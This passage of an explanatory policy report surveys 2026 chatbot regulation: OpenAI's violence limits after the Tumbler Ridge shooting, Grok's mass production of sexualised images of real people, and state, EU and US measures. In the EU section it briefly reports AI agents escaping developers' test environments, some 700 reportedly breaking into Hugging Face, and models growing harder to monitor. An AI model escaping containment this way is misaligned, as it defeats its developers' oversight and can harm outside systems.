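On 30 October, OpenAI also announced new limits on what ChatGPT tells people about violence, which it said it would begin introducing within weeks. ChatGPT is to give fewer details about past mass attacks and their perpetrators, including facts that other websites publish. It is not to reconstruct an attack, including the weapons used and how the attacker obtained them, or compare in detail how much harm different attacks caused. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that these limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". Users can still ask how attacks affected victims and how to recognise warning signs.

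A historian will therefore get the same restricted answer as someone looking for an example to copy. OpenAI no longer has to guess the user's intention, which it did badly in the Tumbler Ridge case, but the chatbot will also refuse some legitimate requests. A determined person can still find the facts elsewhere, but the rule can stop the chatbot from assembling them and discussing them at length with someone fixated on violence.

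Other measures depend on the user's behaviour. If recent chats contain warning signs, ChatGPT is to be more careful with information that someone could misuse. If a user seems to be fixating on seriously harming another person, it will be able to end the chat automatically, and after several such endings OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account. These responses can begin at a much lower level of suspicion than a police referral, because a mistake would interrupt a harmless user's chat but not send police to their home. If OpenAI used them for the 1.2 million false alarms in the invented example, many people would be annoyed but none would be exposed to an investigation.

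ChatGPT will withhold practical information about weapons and security systems from teenagers even when the question "appears harmless", according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. OpenAI says it has strengthened its age prediction, which now keeps checking for new signs that a user is under 18. The limit will work only if the age prediction works, and the prediction failed in tests that Common Sense Media had published earlier that month. This weakness also matters for Tumbler Ridge because the judge in the California cases has described the shooter as having identified herself to ChatGPT as a minor.

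The October rules match the later revelations better than they match Ottawa's first demands. In February the ministers asked mainly about reporting, detection and local support. The published conversations then drew attention to ChatGPT's own answers. After Mother Jones published its first report in September, the federal government said it raised "serious questions" about OpenAI, according to the headline of Vennavally-Rao (2026). The new rules came eight months after the ministers' meeting, 39 days after British Columbia sued and 16 days after eight US states did. Canadian pressure may have contributed, but judging by the timing, there is at least as much reason to credit the press and the lawsuits.

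It is too early to tell whether the rules work. In November the Southport Inquiry, a British public inquiry set up after the murder of three girls in 2024, heard that ChatGPT had refused 48% of requests for information on launching terrorist attacks in tests by the think tank Tech Against Terrorism, while other models had refused 80%. These figures come from *Southport Inquiry*, a summary by the news aggregator HeadTopics. A refusal rate is a rough measure because a chatbot can answer a question but leave out the dangerous part. OpenAI had also barely begun to introduce the new limits. Brian Fishman, who heads OpenAI's policy on strategic risks, told the inquiry that the company's referral process had improved since the shooting.

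OpenAI has promised more evidence in a Community Safety Report, due in early 2027 and every six months after that. The first will cover the second half of 2026 and include data and anonymised examples, according to TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori*. OpenAI will choose the examples itself. The referral figure would be meaningful only if the report also included how many cases reviewers examined and how many they decided not to refer.

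### The order to release the conversations

OpenAI gave the shooter's chat logs to the federal police after the killings but refused British Columbia's request to see them. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered their public release in the California lawsuits, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had opposed release, citing Canadian privacy law, the continuing police investigation and a US statute on electronic communications. Corley found these reasons insufficient and noted that the police had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. She allowed only narrow redactions, including of advice on making explosives and other weapons.

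Once the logs are public, outside experts can judge whether the June 2025 conversations suggested an imminent attack. The plaintiffs will still need OpenAI's internal messages to establish who at the company wanted to call the police and who refused. They can demand those messages through discovery if their cases stay in California.

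## The international response to Grok's image editing

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX and renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence. People can use Grok through its app and website or on Musk's social network X, where a Grok account replies publicly to posts. On 29 December 2025, according to The Independent, X added a feature for altering real photographs. Users could make Grok undress the person in a photograph or put them in a sexual pose, and the account posted the results on X. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* dates the flood of such images to 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini.

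The misuse was foreseeable, since the Consumer Federation of America and other groups had asked US regulators in August 2025 to investigate how xAI's service helped people make nonconsensual intimate images, according to Crowell & Moring's *Federal and State Regulators Target AI Chatbots and Intimate Imagery* (2025). In January several governments responded at once. Some of them could block Grok or investigate X under existing law, whereas Canada's ministers had no statute to use against OpenAI.

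### Estimates of the scale

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced in the 11 days after the launch. It sorted the sample with the help of AI, according to heise online's *Analyses*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised, or about 3 million when scaled up to all the images. CCDH also found 101 sexualised images in the sample that appeared to show children, and estimated that Grok had produced more than 23,000 in total.

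For a random sample of this size, the sampling error on the 65% is less than one percentage point. The estimate for children is less precise because it is based on 101 images. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging from a picture whether someone is a child adds further error. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but that figure is the middle of the estimate, not the minimum. CCDH also did not assess whether the people pictured had consented, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, so some of the 3 million may have been harmless.

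The New York Times used a different method, described in an article in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). It collected 525,000 images that Grok had posted between 1 and 7 January. One AI model identified the images of women, another classified these as sexual or not, and people checked a selection by hand. The newspaper estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. This is closer to CCDH's estimate than the headline totals suggest, because CCDH's figure for women alone was almost 2 million, according to The Independent.

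Euronews (2026) reports about 6,700 sexualised images an hour in early January. The Times's total works out at about 8,300 an hour and CCDH's at 11,400. The Times and CCDH counts stopped at about the time xAI introduced its first restriction, so they can't show whether any later fix reduced the number.

### xAI's changes in January

The Associated Press reported that journalists who asked about the images at first received only the reply "legacy media lies". Mann (2026) reports in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* that Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and set a deadline of 9 January. On 8 or 9 January (reports differ), image creation and editing became available only to paying subscribers.

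xAI said that charging users would allow it to hold abusers accountable. Paying customers are indeed easier to identify, but anyone willing to pay could still make the same images. The state of Virginia later argued that the restriction "simply made that generation profitable", as Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*, reported.

Late on 14 January, xAI announced two further measures. The Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. xAI would also block content in countries where the content was illegal.

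| Date in 2026 | Government action | Legal force | Change to Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom contacts X and sets a deadline | Ofcom can fine X, but only after an investigation | |
| Early January | The European Commission orders X to keep its internal records on Grok | Binding, but requires no new safeguard | |
| 8 or 9 January | | | Image tools limited to subscribers |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation of X | X must answer requests for information | |
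| Before the 14 January announcement | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok | Binding within each country | |
| 14 January | California opens an investigation | Can lead to a lawsuit | Block on editing real people; blocks by country |
| By mid-January | India demands stricter controls; the Philippines prepares a block | A warning and a threat | |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens a formal investigation of X | Can lead to a fine | |

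xAI made both changes before any regulator had reached a finding or imposed a fine over the images. The first came at Ofcom's deadline, which suggests that the deadline mattered. The second is harder to explain, because Ofcom had just opened its investigation, two countries had cut off the service and California announced its inquiry on the same day. Ta Nea's *Στο στόχαστρο της Κομισιόν η πλατφόρμα Χ του Ιλον Μασκ* (2026) attributes the second change to pressure from European regulators, but the blocks in Asia were the only measures that had already cost xAI any users.

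A national block stops every use of the service in that country, harmful or not, and gives the company a reason to negotiate if it wants those users back. Rankin describes the Indonesian and Malaysian bans as temporary. Neither ban could fully protect people in those countries, because someone abroad could still use Grok to edit a photograph of a woman in Jakarta and publish the result.

### The account, the app and the website

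The announcement of 14 January promised to block edits by "the Grok account", which answers posts on X. Grok's own app and website also offered image tools. On 22 January, Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted that the app reportedly still undressed real people in images. Virginia alleges that users could still make such images on both the app and the website. Reuters found in its own tests that Grok continued to produce sexualised images of people even when told that those people had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

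These results are hard to reconcile with a later statement from Ofcom. In October, it wrote that after talks in January, xAI had also blocked people from generating or viewing images of real people in revealing clothing on the separate Grok service. The block may have come after Engadget's report, applied only in some countries or worked badly. Digital Policy Alert records that Ofcom announced an audit of X and of Grok on X for February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled. Ofcom's October update gave no results from that audit.

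A single forbidden image obtained by a journalist shows that a safeguard can fail, but not how often. To measure how well a fix works, as the second face-analysis audit did, testers would have to send the same requests to the account, the app and the website, from several countries, after every announced fix. They would have to use pictures of adults who had agreed to take part.

Blocking new edits also leaves the old ones online. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit images still on the Grok platform. By then a US law required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request, but victims can only request the removal of images they know about.

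xAI could have avoided much of this by switching off the editing of people everywhere until it had a safeguard that worked. Grok is a hosted service, so this could have taken effect within hours, as Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 did. xAI instead restricted Grok one group of users, one service and one country at a time, and each restriction left another way to make the images.

### Safeguards that stop at the border

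Online services usually apply country rules by checking a user's IP address, which identifies an internet connection and indicates its approximate location. Ofcom's October update describes several such restrictions. After further talks, xAI stopped people with UK IP addresses from viewing, making or sharing pornographic content with the image tool in the separate Grok service. It also stopped its companion chatbots, including one called Ani, from having sexually explicit conversations with UK users.

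Ofcom obtained these changes even though its legal power over that service was doubtful. In February it had said that its investigation did not cover xAI, because the UK's Online Safety Act limits what it can do about images made by standalone chatbots (MLex, *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI*, 2026). Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* explains that the Act treats an AI-generated picture shared on a social network like any other post, but does not cover a chatbot that lets users talk only to the chatbot itself, does not search several websites and cannot produce pornography.

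xAI still had reasons to cooperate. Ofcom was investigating X, another of Musk's companies, and could fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. It was also still discussing with xAI how far the Act applied to Grok. A regulator with a strong case against one product can apparently get changes to a related product that the law barely reaches.

Country-by-country rules make sense for material such as pornography made with consenting adults, which a company can reasonably show to adults where it is legal and withhold elsewhere. The rules make much less sense for fake nudes of real people, because the block depends on where the user is, while the harm falls on the person in the picture. A man in a country that allows such images can edit a photograph of a woman in Britain, and the result can reach her colleagues within hours. Users can also disguise their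 location with a virtual private network, which routes their traffic through another country.

This approach also gives people protection in proportion to their government's influence. The UK's regulator spent most of 2026 negotiating with xAI and got additional blocks on pornography and companion chatbots. A smaller country with no such regulator would probably have to threaten a complete ban to get the company's attention.

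### Pressure through app stores and payment companies

In January critics also called on Apple and Google to remove Grok and X from their app stores. Most people install phone apps through these stores, and neither company needs a developer's consent to stop distributing an app. The threat of removal can therefore influence a developer that ignores criticism. It can also be used against a service that falls into a gap in the law, as Grok's own app did in the UK.

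Removing the apps from app stores would have been another partial fix, because people who have already installed an app can usually keep using it, and the Grok website would have stayed open. Removing X would also have taken a social network away from many people who had never used it to make such images. The Grok app was still in use in October, when Ofcom described the new UK restrictions on it.

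The European Commission sent formal questions to Apple's App Store, Google Play, Google Search and Meta on 2 December 2026, the day an EU ban on AI systems that make such images began to apply. It asked how they kept "nudification" apps from spreading and what they did to stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal ones, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The questions covered nudification apps as a class and came 11 months after the worst of the Grok episode.

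Payment companies also have some influence, and they have more when a feature is available only to subscribers. State attorneys general wrote to payment platforms in August 2025, asking them to stop authorising payments for creating AI-generated pornography, according to Crowell & Moring. In the most serious cases, a UK court can order payment providers and advertisers to withdraw from a platform, or internet providers to block it. Ofcom must apply for the order, and the court must find it proportionate.

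### The investigations by December 2026

Ofcom called the January changes a "welcome development" but continued its investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. The UK's privacy regulator also opened an investigation. Nine months later, Ofcom had neither made a finding against X nor cleared it, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom must send X a provisional notice and let X respond before it can reach a decision.

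The investigation did lead X to fix one problem that had little to do with Grok. Ofcom found that some accounts without a verified age could see pornography on X, and X corrected this when Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then stopped examining whether X had met its duties to protect children and concentrated on illegal content. Dropping an issue once a company has fixed it brings safeguards sooner and encourages the company to cooperate, but it also teaches the company that it can wait for the regulator to find a fault and still avoid a penalty.

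The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The European Commission is investigating whether X should have sent it a special risk assessment before adding Grok's functions, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). An EU official told reporters in January that xAI's restrictions did not settle the wider concerns. On the day the investigation opened, Musk posted a joke about how hard it was "to get the moderation just right", which Newsbeast's *Επίσημη έρευνα κατά του ΑΙ chatbot του Έλον Μασκ, Grok* reproduced.

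The Commission had still not decided the case on 3 December, when Vergnolle published her analysis. She found that none of the three annual risk reports X had produced under the Act assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". In her view, Grok is either part of X or a system related to it, so X had to include it. If the Commission disagrees, a platform could add a risky chatbot and leave it out of its risk reports. She also cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. A team that small could hardly have tested every fix on the account, the app and the website.

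The EU had fined X €120 million in December 2025, but for other breaches, including misleading design and poor access to data for researchers. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new ban on nudification tools when it had not finished enforcing the Digital Services Act. That act deals with how a platform manages risk, while the ban applies to the AI system itself, wherever people use it. But her doubt is reasonable, because the ban also has to be enforced.

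French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites. In the United States, Virginia and Oregon each sued several of Musk's companies on 23 November 2026 under their consumer-protection laws. Virginia says the companies left out safeguards that most major developers use and marketed a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity. It also cites a published instruction for Grok to "assume good intent". British Columbia makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's guidelines in the Tumbler Ridge case.

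The company responded that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it bans explicit images of real people made without their consent. The first restriction came about eight days after the surge in images began. By CCDH's estimate, Grok produced an average of about 270,000 sexualised images a day.

Virginia also alleges that X's statements in January about the new restrictions were "false, deceptive or misleading", because the app and the website could still produce the images. The companies could reply that they had promised to restrict only the Grok account. The court would then have to decide how an ordinary person would have understood the announcement. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, the companies' gains from the conduct and an order against further violations. If Virginia wins on this point, a developer that announces a safeguard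 for one version of its product will have to make clear which versions still lack it.

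## Laws that order safeguards on systems in use

Ofcom had to bargain with xAI over Grok's own app because British law barely covered it. Legislators who want firmer results can either list the safeguards that every company must add or give a regulator corrective power, the legal power to order a company to change, restrict, withdraw or recall a product already on the market. California and New York have passed laws that list safeguards for chatbots, while the European Union has given its regulator corrective power over the large models behind them. In June 2026 the US government used export controls instead to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

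### California's SB 243

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 243 on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Megan Garcia campaigned for it while suing Character.AI. The law, California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers any system that gives human-like answers and can meet a user's social needs, including by keeping up a relationship over several conversations. It exempts customer-service bots, simple voice assistants and video game characters that can't discuss subjects such as self-harm. The definition depends on what a chatbot can do rather than how a company markets it, so it probably includes general assistants such as ChatGPT.

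The operator, meaning whoever offers the chatbot to people in California, must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think otherwise. The operator may not let the chatbot talk to anyone without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. It must also publish the details of the protocol. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexual images for minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

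Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for a court order, lawyers' fees, and actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. They do not have to prove that a chatbot is a defective product, a claim OpenAI disputes in its other cases. The law also preserves all existing legal claims, so a company can't defeat a negligence suit merely by showing that it complied with SB 243.

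SB 243 requires a protocol but sets no standard for how often it must work. ChatGPT for Teens sometimes offered no crisis resource in Common Sense Media's tests. A court may have to decide whether a company that has a protocol breaks the law each time the protocol fails.

From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made and what protocols they use. An earlier version of the bill would also have made them count how often a chatbot brought up suicide with a user, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers tackle potential dangers of AI chatbots* (2025). The final text omits that count, which, unlike the number of referrals, would have described the chatbot's own conduct. A rise in referrals could mean better detection or more users in distress.

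### New York's twelve prohibited features

A New York law much like California's took effect in November 2025. It requires companies to tell users of companion chatbots that they are not talking to a human and to have protocols for suicidal users, as The Indian Express' *How New York's proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* (2026) explains. On 28 October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and regulates how a chatbot behaves toward anyone under 18.

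The New York State Senate bill *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) applies to any generative AI system that converses and adapts its answers to the user, so it covers ChatGPT. It prohibits twelve "unsafe AI companion features". With a minor, a chatbot may not suggest that it is alive or has feelings, claim a personal or professional relationship, present itself as an authority figure, offer personal opinions, or flatter. It may not ask unprompted questions about the minor's emotions or encourage them to keep secrets from adults. The list also includes sexual content and the promotion of suicide, disordered eating and drug abuse.

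A company may offer these features to a user only after using a permitted method to confirm that the user is an adult. It may rely on a user's own statement of age only if the user says they are a minor. The company must offer more than one way to prove age, including one that either needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. It must delete the information after the check.

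The state attorney general enforces the law, which gives families no new right to sue. A court can impose penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, award damages, take the company's profits from the violation, and order it to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on that data. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, an Associated Press story published by Boston 25 News, also lists shutting down the chatbot as a possible penalty. The law does not mention a shutdown, but a court can forbid further violations, even before a final judgment. A company that could not make its chatbot comply would then have to stop offering it to minors.

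New York requires deeper changes than California does. A developer can add reminders and crisis referrals without changing the model. But flattery and claims of emotion come from the way the model writes, so to curb them the developer has to retrain it, rewrite its standing instructions or screen its answers. Companies will also need tests for flattery, which OpenAI lacked when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

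One of the twelve prohibitions could weaken other safeguards. It bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's health or personal matters that it acquired more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. This should make it harder for a chatbot to pose as an old friend. Read literally, the prohibition could also stop a chatbot from considering that a teenager who seems calm today wrote about suicide yesterday. The attorney general can issue rules under the law and could use them to clarify that companies may keep such information for safety purposes.

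### The GUARD Act in Congress

The GUARD Act would apply similar restrictions across the United States. As introduced in 2025, it would ban minors from using AI companions, require every chatbot user to open an account and prove their age, and make chatbots disclose every 30 minutes that they are not human, according to Mondaq's *Are AI Chatbots Here To Help Or Harm—or Both?*. It would also create criminal penalties for companies that give minors access to chatbots that produce sexually explicit content.

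The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously in April 2026. In June it was waiting for a full Senate vote, with no date set (Tulfo and Liu, 2026, *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids*). At the end of October, the Associated Press still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

### Developers' part in writing the state laws

Technology companies have opposed some chatbot bills and helped shape others. TechNet, an industry association, and the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that SB 243 would burden general-purpose models unnecessarily. The industry also lobbied against AB 1064, a stricter bill that reached Newsom at the same time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI chatbot safety bills under threat as Newsom ponders restrictions* (2025). Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064. The veto doesn't prove that the lobbying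 worked, because Newsom had his own reasons to favour the milder bill, since he wanted to keep AI companies in the state.

In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared chatbot bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All six closely resembled a law that Oregon had just passed, but differed from it in ways that favoured companies. Five exempted chatbots built into another service, which could have excused companies such as Google and Meta. The bills limited who could sue, in some cases to the attorney general alone. They also narrowed when a company had to treat a user as a child. The rules for minors in Arizona's bill, for example, covered only those with accounts.

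Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative proposed changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. The company did not answer Transformer's questions about the exemptions or its role in the drafting. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google, said he had seen no model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". The Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, said that lobbyists supply complete bills and then use other groups to make the bills appear to have local support.

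This evidence shows that Google tried to influence the bills, but not that it wrote them. Legislators often copy one another, and some of the suspicious features also appear in laws in which Google had no known part. For example, New York's law leaves enforcement to the attorney general, and SB 243 protects minors only if the operator knows they are minors. The exemption for chatbots inside other services is stronger evidence because it suits companies that put their chatbots into search engines and social networks.

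A later version of the Colorado bill narrows the exemption. An app store or search engine does not count as a chatbot's operator "solely because" it provides access to the chatbot. Google would therefore not be responsible for every chatbot people find through its search engine, but it would struggle to use this wording to exempt its own chatbots.

Campaigners draft bills too. State senator Kristen Gonzalez, who introduced New York's bill, developed it with the attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate. The partnership was public from the start, so opponents knew who had helped write the bill. Legislators in other states did not have the same information because Google stayed silent.

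### Free speech, conflicting rules and access for teenagers

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accepted that the government probably has a compelling interest in preventing suicide. But it objected that SB 243 was not "narrowly tailored or precise", which US courts generally require of a law that restricts speech because of its content. The judge in Garcia's case did not decide whether a chatbot's output counts as speech.

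New York's law is more vulnerable to this objection. US courts usually accept a duty to disclose a plain fact, such as that a chatbot is a machine, more readily than a ban on opinions or flattery. *NY Bars AI Chatbots From Using Emotional Tactics With Kids* (Atkins, 2026) reports that business groups called the law unconstitutionally vague and too broad as soon as Hochul signed it. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told the Associated Press that several categories are undefined, which leaves it unclear when ordinary responsiveness becomes illegal. For example, it is hard to say whether praising a pupil's essay counts as flattery.

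The attorney general can settle some of these questions by issuing rules. Both states also wrote their laws so that if a court strikes down one provision, the others remain in force. For example, a court could strike down New York's ban on opinions and leave in place its ban on encouraging self-harm.

Companies also complain about having to follow different rules in different states. Legislators in 49 states and Washington, D.C., have introduced 464 bills on chatbot safeguards and AI in health care since 2025, according to figures that Tulfo and Liu cite. Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, count nearly 100 bills specifically on chatbots in 2026 and call the resulting rules increasingly fragmented.

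State laws can differ without conflicting. If one requires a reminder every three hours and another requires one every 30 minutes, a company can satisfy both by sending one every 30 minutes. It can also apply the strictest rule everywhere so that it doesn't have to separate users by state. Two laws conflict only when one requires what the other forbids. Keeping up with so many laws is still expensive, particularly for small companies.

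Lisa Callan, a Washington state legislator who sponsored a law similar to SB 243, agreed that national rules would be better but said the states couldn't wait. She feared that Congress might override state laws with weaker ones. Her fear is reasonable as long as companies can ask for one national standard without saying how strict it should be.

Opponents also argue that teenagers will lose useful tools. The Chamber of Progress told Congress that the GUARD Act defines chatbots so broadly that it could keep young people from using AI tutors and language-learning programs. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* warned that students from poorer families, who use AI in place of private tutors, would suffer most if companies withdrew such tools.

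New York's law bans only certain chatbot features, so a company can keep teenagers as users by giving them a version without those features. The law exempts tools for research or technical assistance that cannot respond on other subjects, but a general chatbot that a pupil uses as a tutor does not qualify. Some companies may find it cheaper to exclude minors than to redesign the product. Character.AI excluded them from open-ended chat. Supporters of the law accept the risk that companies will exclude minors. Alex Bores, who sponsored it in the State Assembly, cited Adam Raine's death as a reason to act, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

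The age checks also affect adults. New York defines a protected minor as someone the company actually knows to be under 18, but a company can't avoid the law by not asking, because it must check every user's age before offering a prohibited feature. The Business Council calls these two standards contradictory. In practice the duty to check prevails. El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* (2026) explains that companies must apply the restrictions to anyone they have not confirmed is an adult, so an adult who refuses the check will get the version for children.

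### From lists to corrective powers

A list of safeguards can also become outdated. Legislators wrote SB 243 for chatbots that people talk to for hours, and its reminders would do little about an AI agent that acts for a user without much conversation. New York partly avoids this problem by letting the attorney general extend its law to more features that simulate companionship or deceive minors. In September 2026, California passed another law that requires chatbot developers to assess the risks their models pose to children and submit to an independent audit, so the safeguards can change with the risks.

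Colorado's bill ties some duties to what is technically feasible. Critics worried that companies would decide for themselves what is feasible, but Healthier Colorado (2026), a health advocacy group that supports the bill, replied that the test is what technology can do, regardless of cost or convenience. On that reading, the duties grow as technology improves, though a court would need technical experts to apply the test.

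The power to order corrections suits unexpected faults better because the legislature doesn't have to predict them. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, this power over general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk, the most capable ones, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

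The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can use them in four steps.

| Step | What the Commission can do | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers by a deadline | Requests in late August, and more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so | None announced |
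| Request for measures (Article 93) | Ask the developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None announced |
| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None announced |

Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that when the Commission requests information from a company, it must state the legal basis and purpose, and it can fine the company for a misleading answer. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model. Canada's AI Safety Institute, by contrast, spent weeks reaching an agreement with OpenAI on what it would be allowed to see.

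The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request mitigation only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. But the clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate, as every measure must be. The Commission could therefore argue that it may remove a dangerous model from the market without completing an evaluation. It would still have to justify such a severe step, and developers have procedural rights.

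Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that would deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. That power would have helped in the Tumbler Ridge case, where OpenAI's promises to Canada's ministers were not binding. Although Article 93 calls these measures requests, a developer that ignores one can be fined under Article 101.

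Publishing a model's weights does not exempt its developer from the systemic-risk duties, as the news site Arab48 reported in October. But the Commission can only stop the developer from distributing more copies. Models released before August 2025 also have a transition period, so developers get the most time to bring some of the systems in use longest into compliance.

The Act sets different rules for high-risk systems, which include those used for sensitive purposes, such as hiring or credit decisions, and some that form part of regulated products. Their providers must keep monitoring them after sale and report serious incidents. A provider that finds its system breaks the rules must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it without waiting for an order, and national authorities can step in if it does not. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December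 2027 for sensitive uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives the same 2027 date for the related duty of some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights. People rejected by a faulty hiring program will therefore have to rely on older laws until December 2027, although the EU can already use the Act against a faulty chatbot model.

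The EU's new ban on nudification tools carries heavier fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement, and people can also go directly to court, according to The Brussels Times.

### The Commission's first four months

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th, while Mondaq gives the 29th. In one group of requests, the Office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent another group to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

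The November questions were about a more urgent problem. In several tests that year, AI agents had escaped the closed environments where developers were testing them. In the best-known case, some 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many such incidents had happened, which ones had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

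Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A duty to report incidents can't reveal those the company has missed. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on developers' accounts.

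In November several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and some researchers urged EU leaders to use every step the Act provides, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market, and to build the capacity to verify developers' claims. Virkkunen had said that information requests always come first and that investigations could follow. Four months is not long for a new regulator, and an order based on a weak investigation might fail in court. But if a released model were causing serious harm, the Commission would need to act much faster than it has so far, and nobody yet knows whether it can.

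### The US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic shut down Fable 5 in response to an order. Its statement, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026), described the order as an export control directive that cited national security authorities. The order also covered Mythos 5 and applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. It probably covered those inside the country because US export rules generally treat giving them controlled technology as an export.

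Export controls determine who may receive a technology, not how safe it must be, so the order required no particular safeguard. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, it could have complied by serving only Americans and changing nothing else. Anthropic called the order disproportionate, according to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

In late June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to about 100 US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June the Department of Commerce lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic began restoring access to Fable 5 the next day. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the ban on Fable 5 after Anthropic "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks", according to a Financial Times report cited in Engadget's *US government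 allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

The order led to Fable 5's new classifier far sooner than the Commission could expect to complete its four steps. But the agreement Lutnick described is too general for outsiders to check. Foreign customers also lost a service because of a decision their own governments had no part in. The Department of Commerce could impose the controls again if it decides that Anthropic has broken the agreement. Anthropic would then have to cut off all its customers a second time, unless it had found a way to check their nationality.

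## Contracts that fix or remove safeguards

A government can also change an AI system through the terms of its purchases. In early 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used its buying power to demand that Anthropic drop two limits on the use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused, the government retaliated, and the lawsuits that followed made much of the negotiation public.

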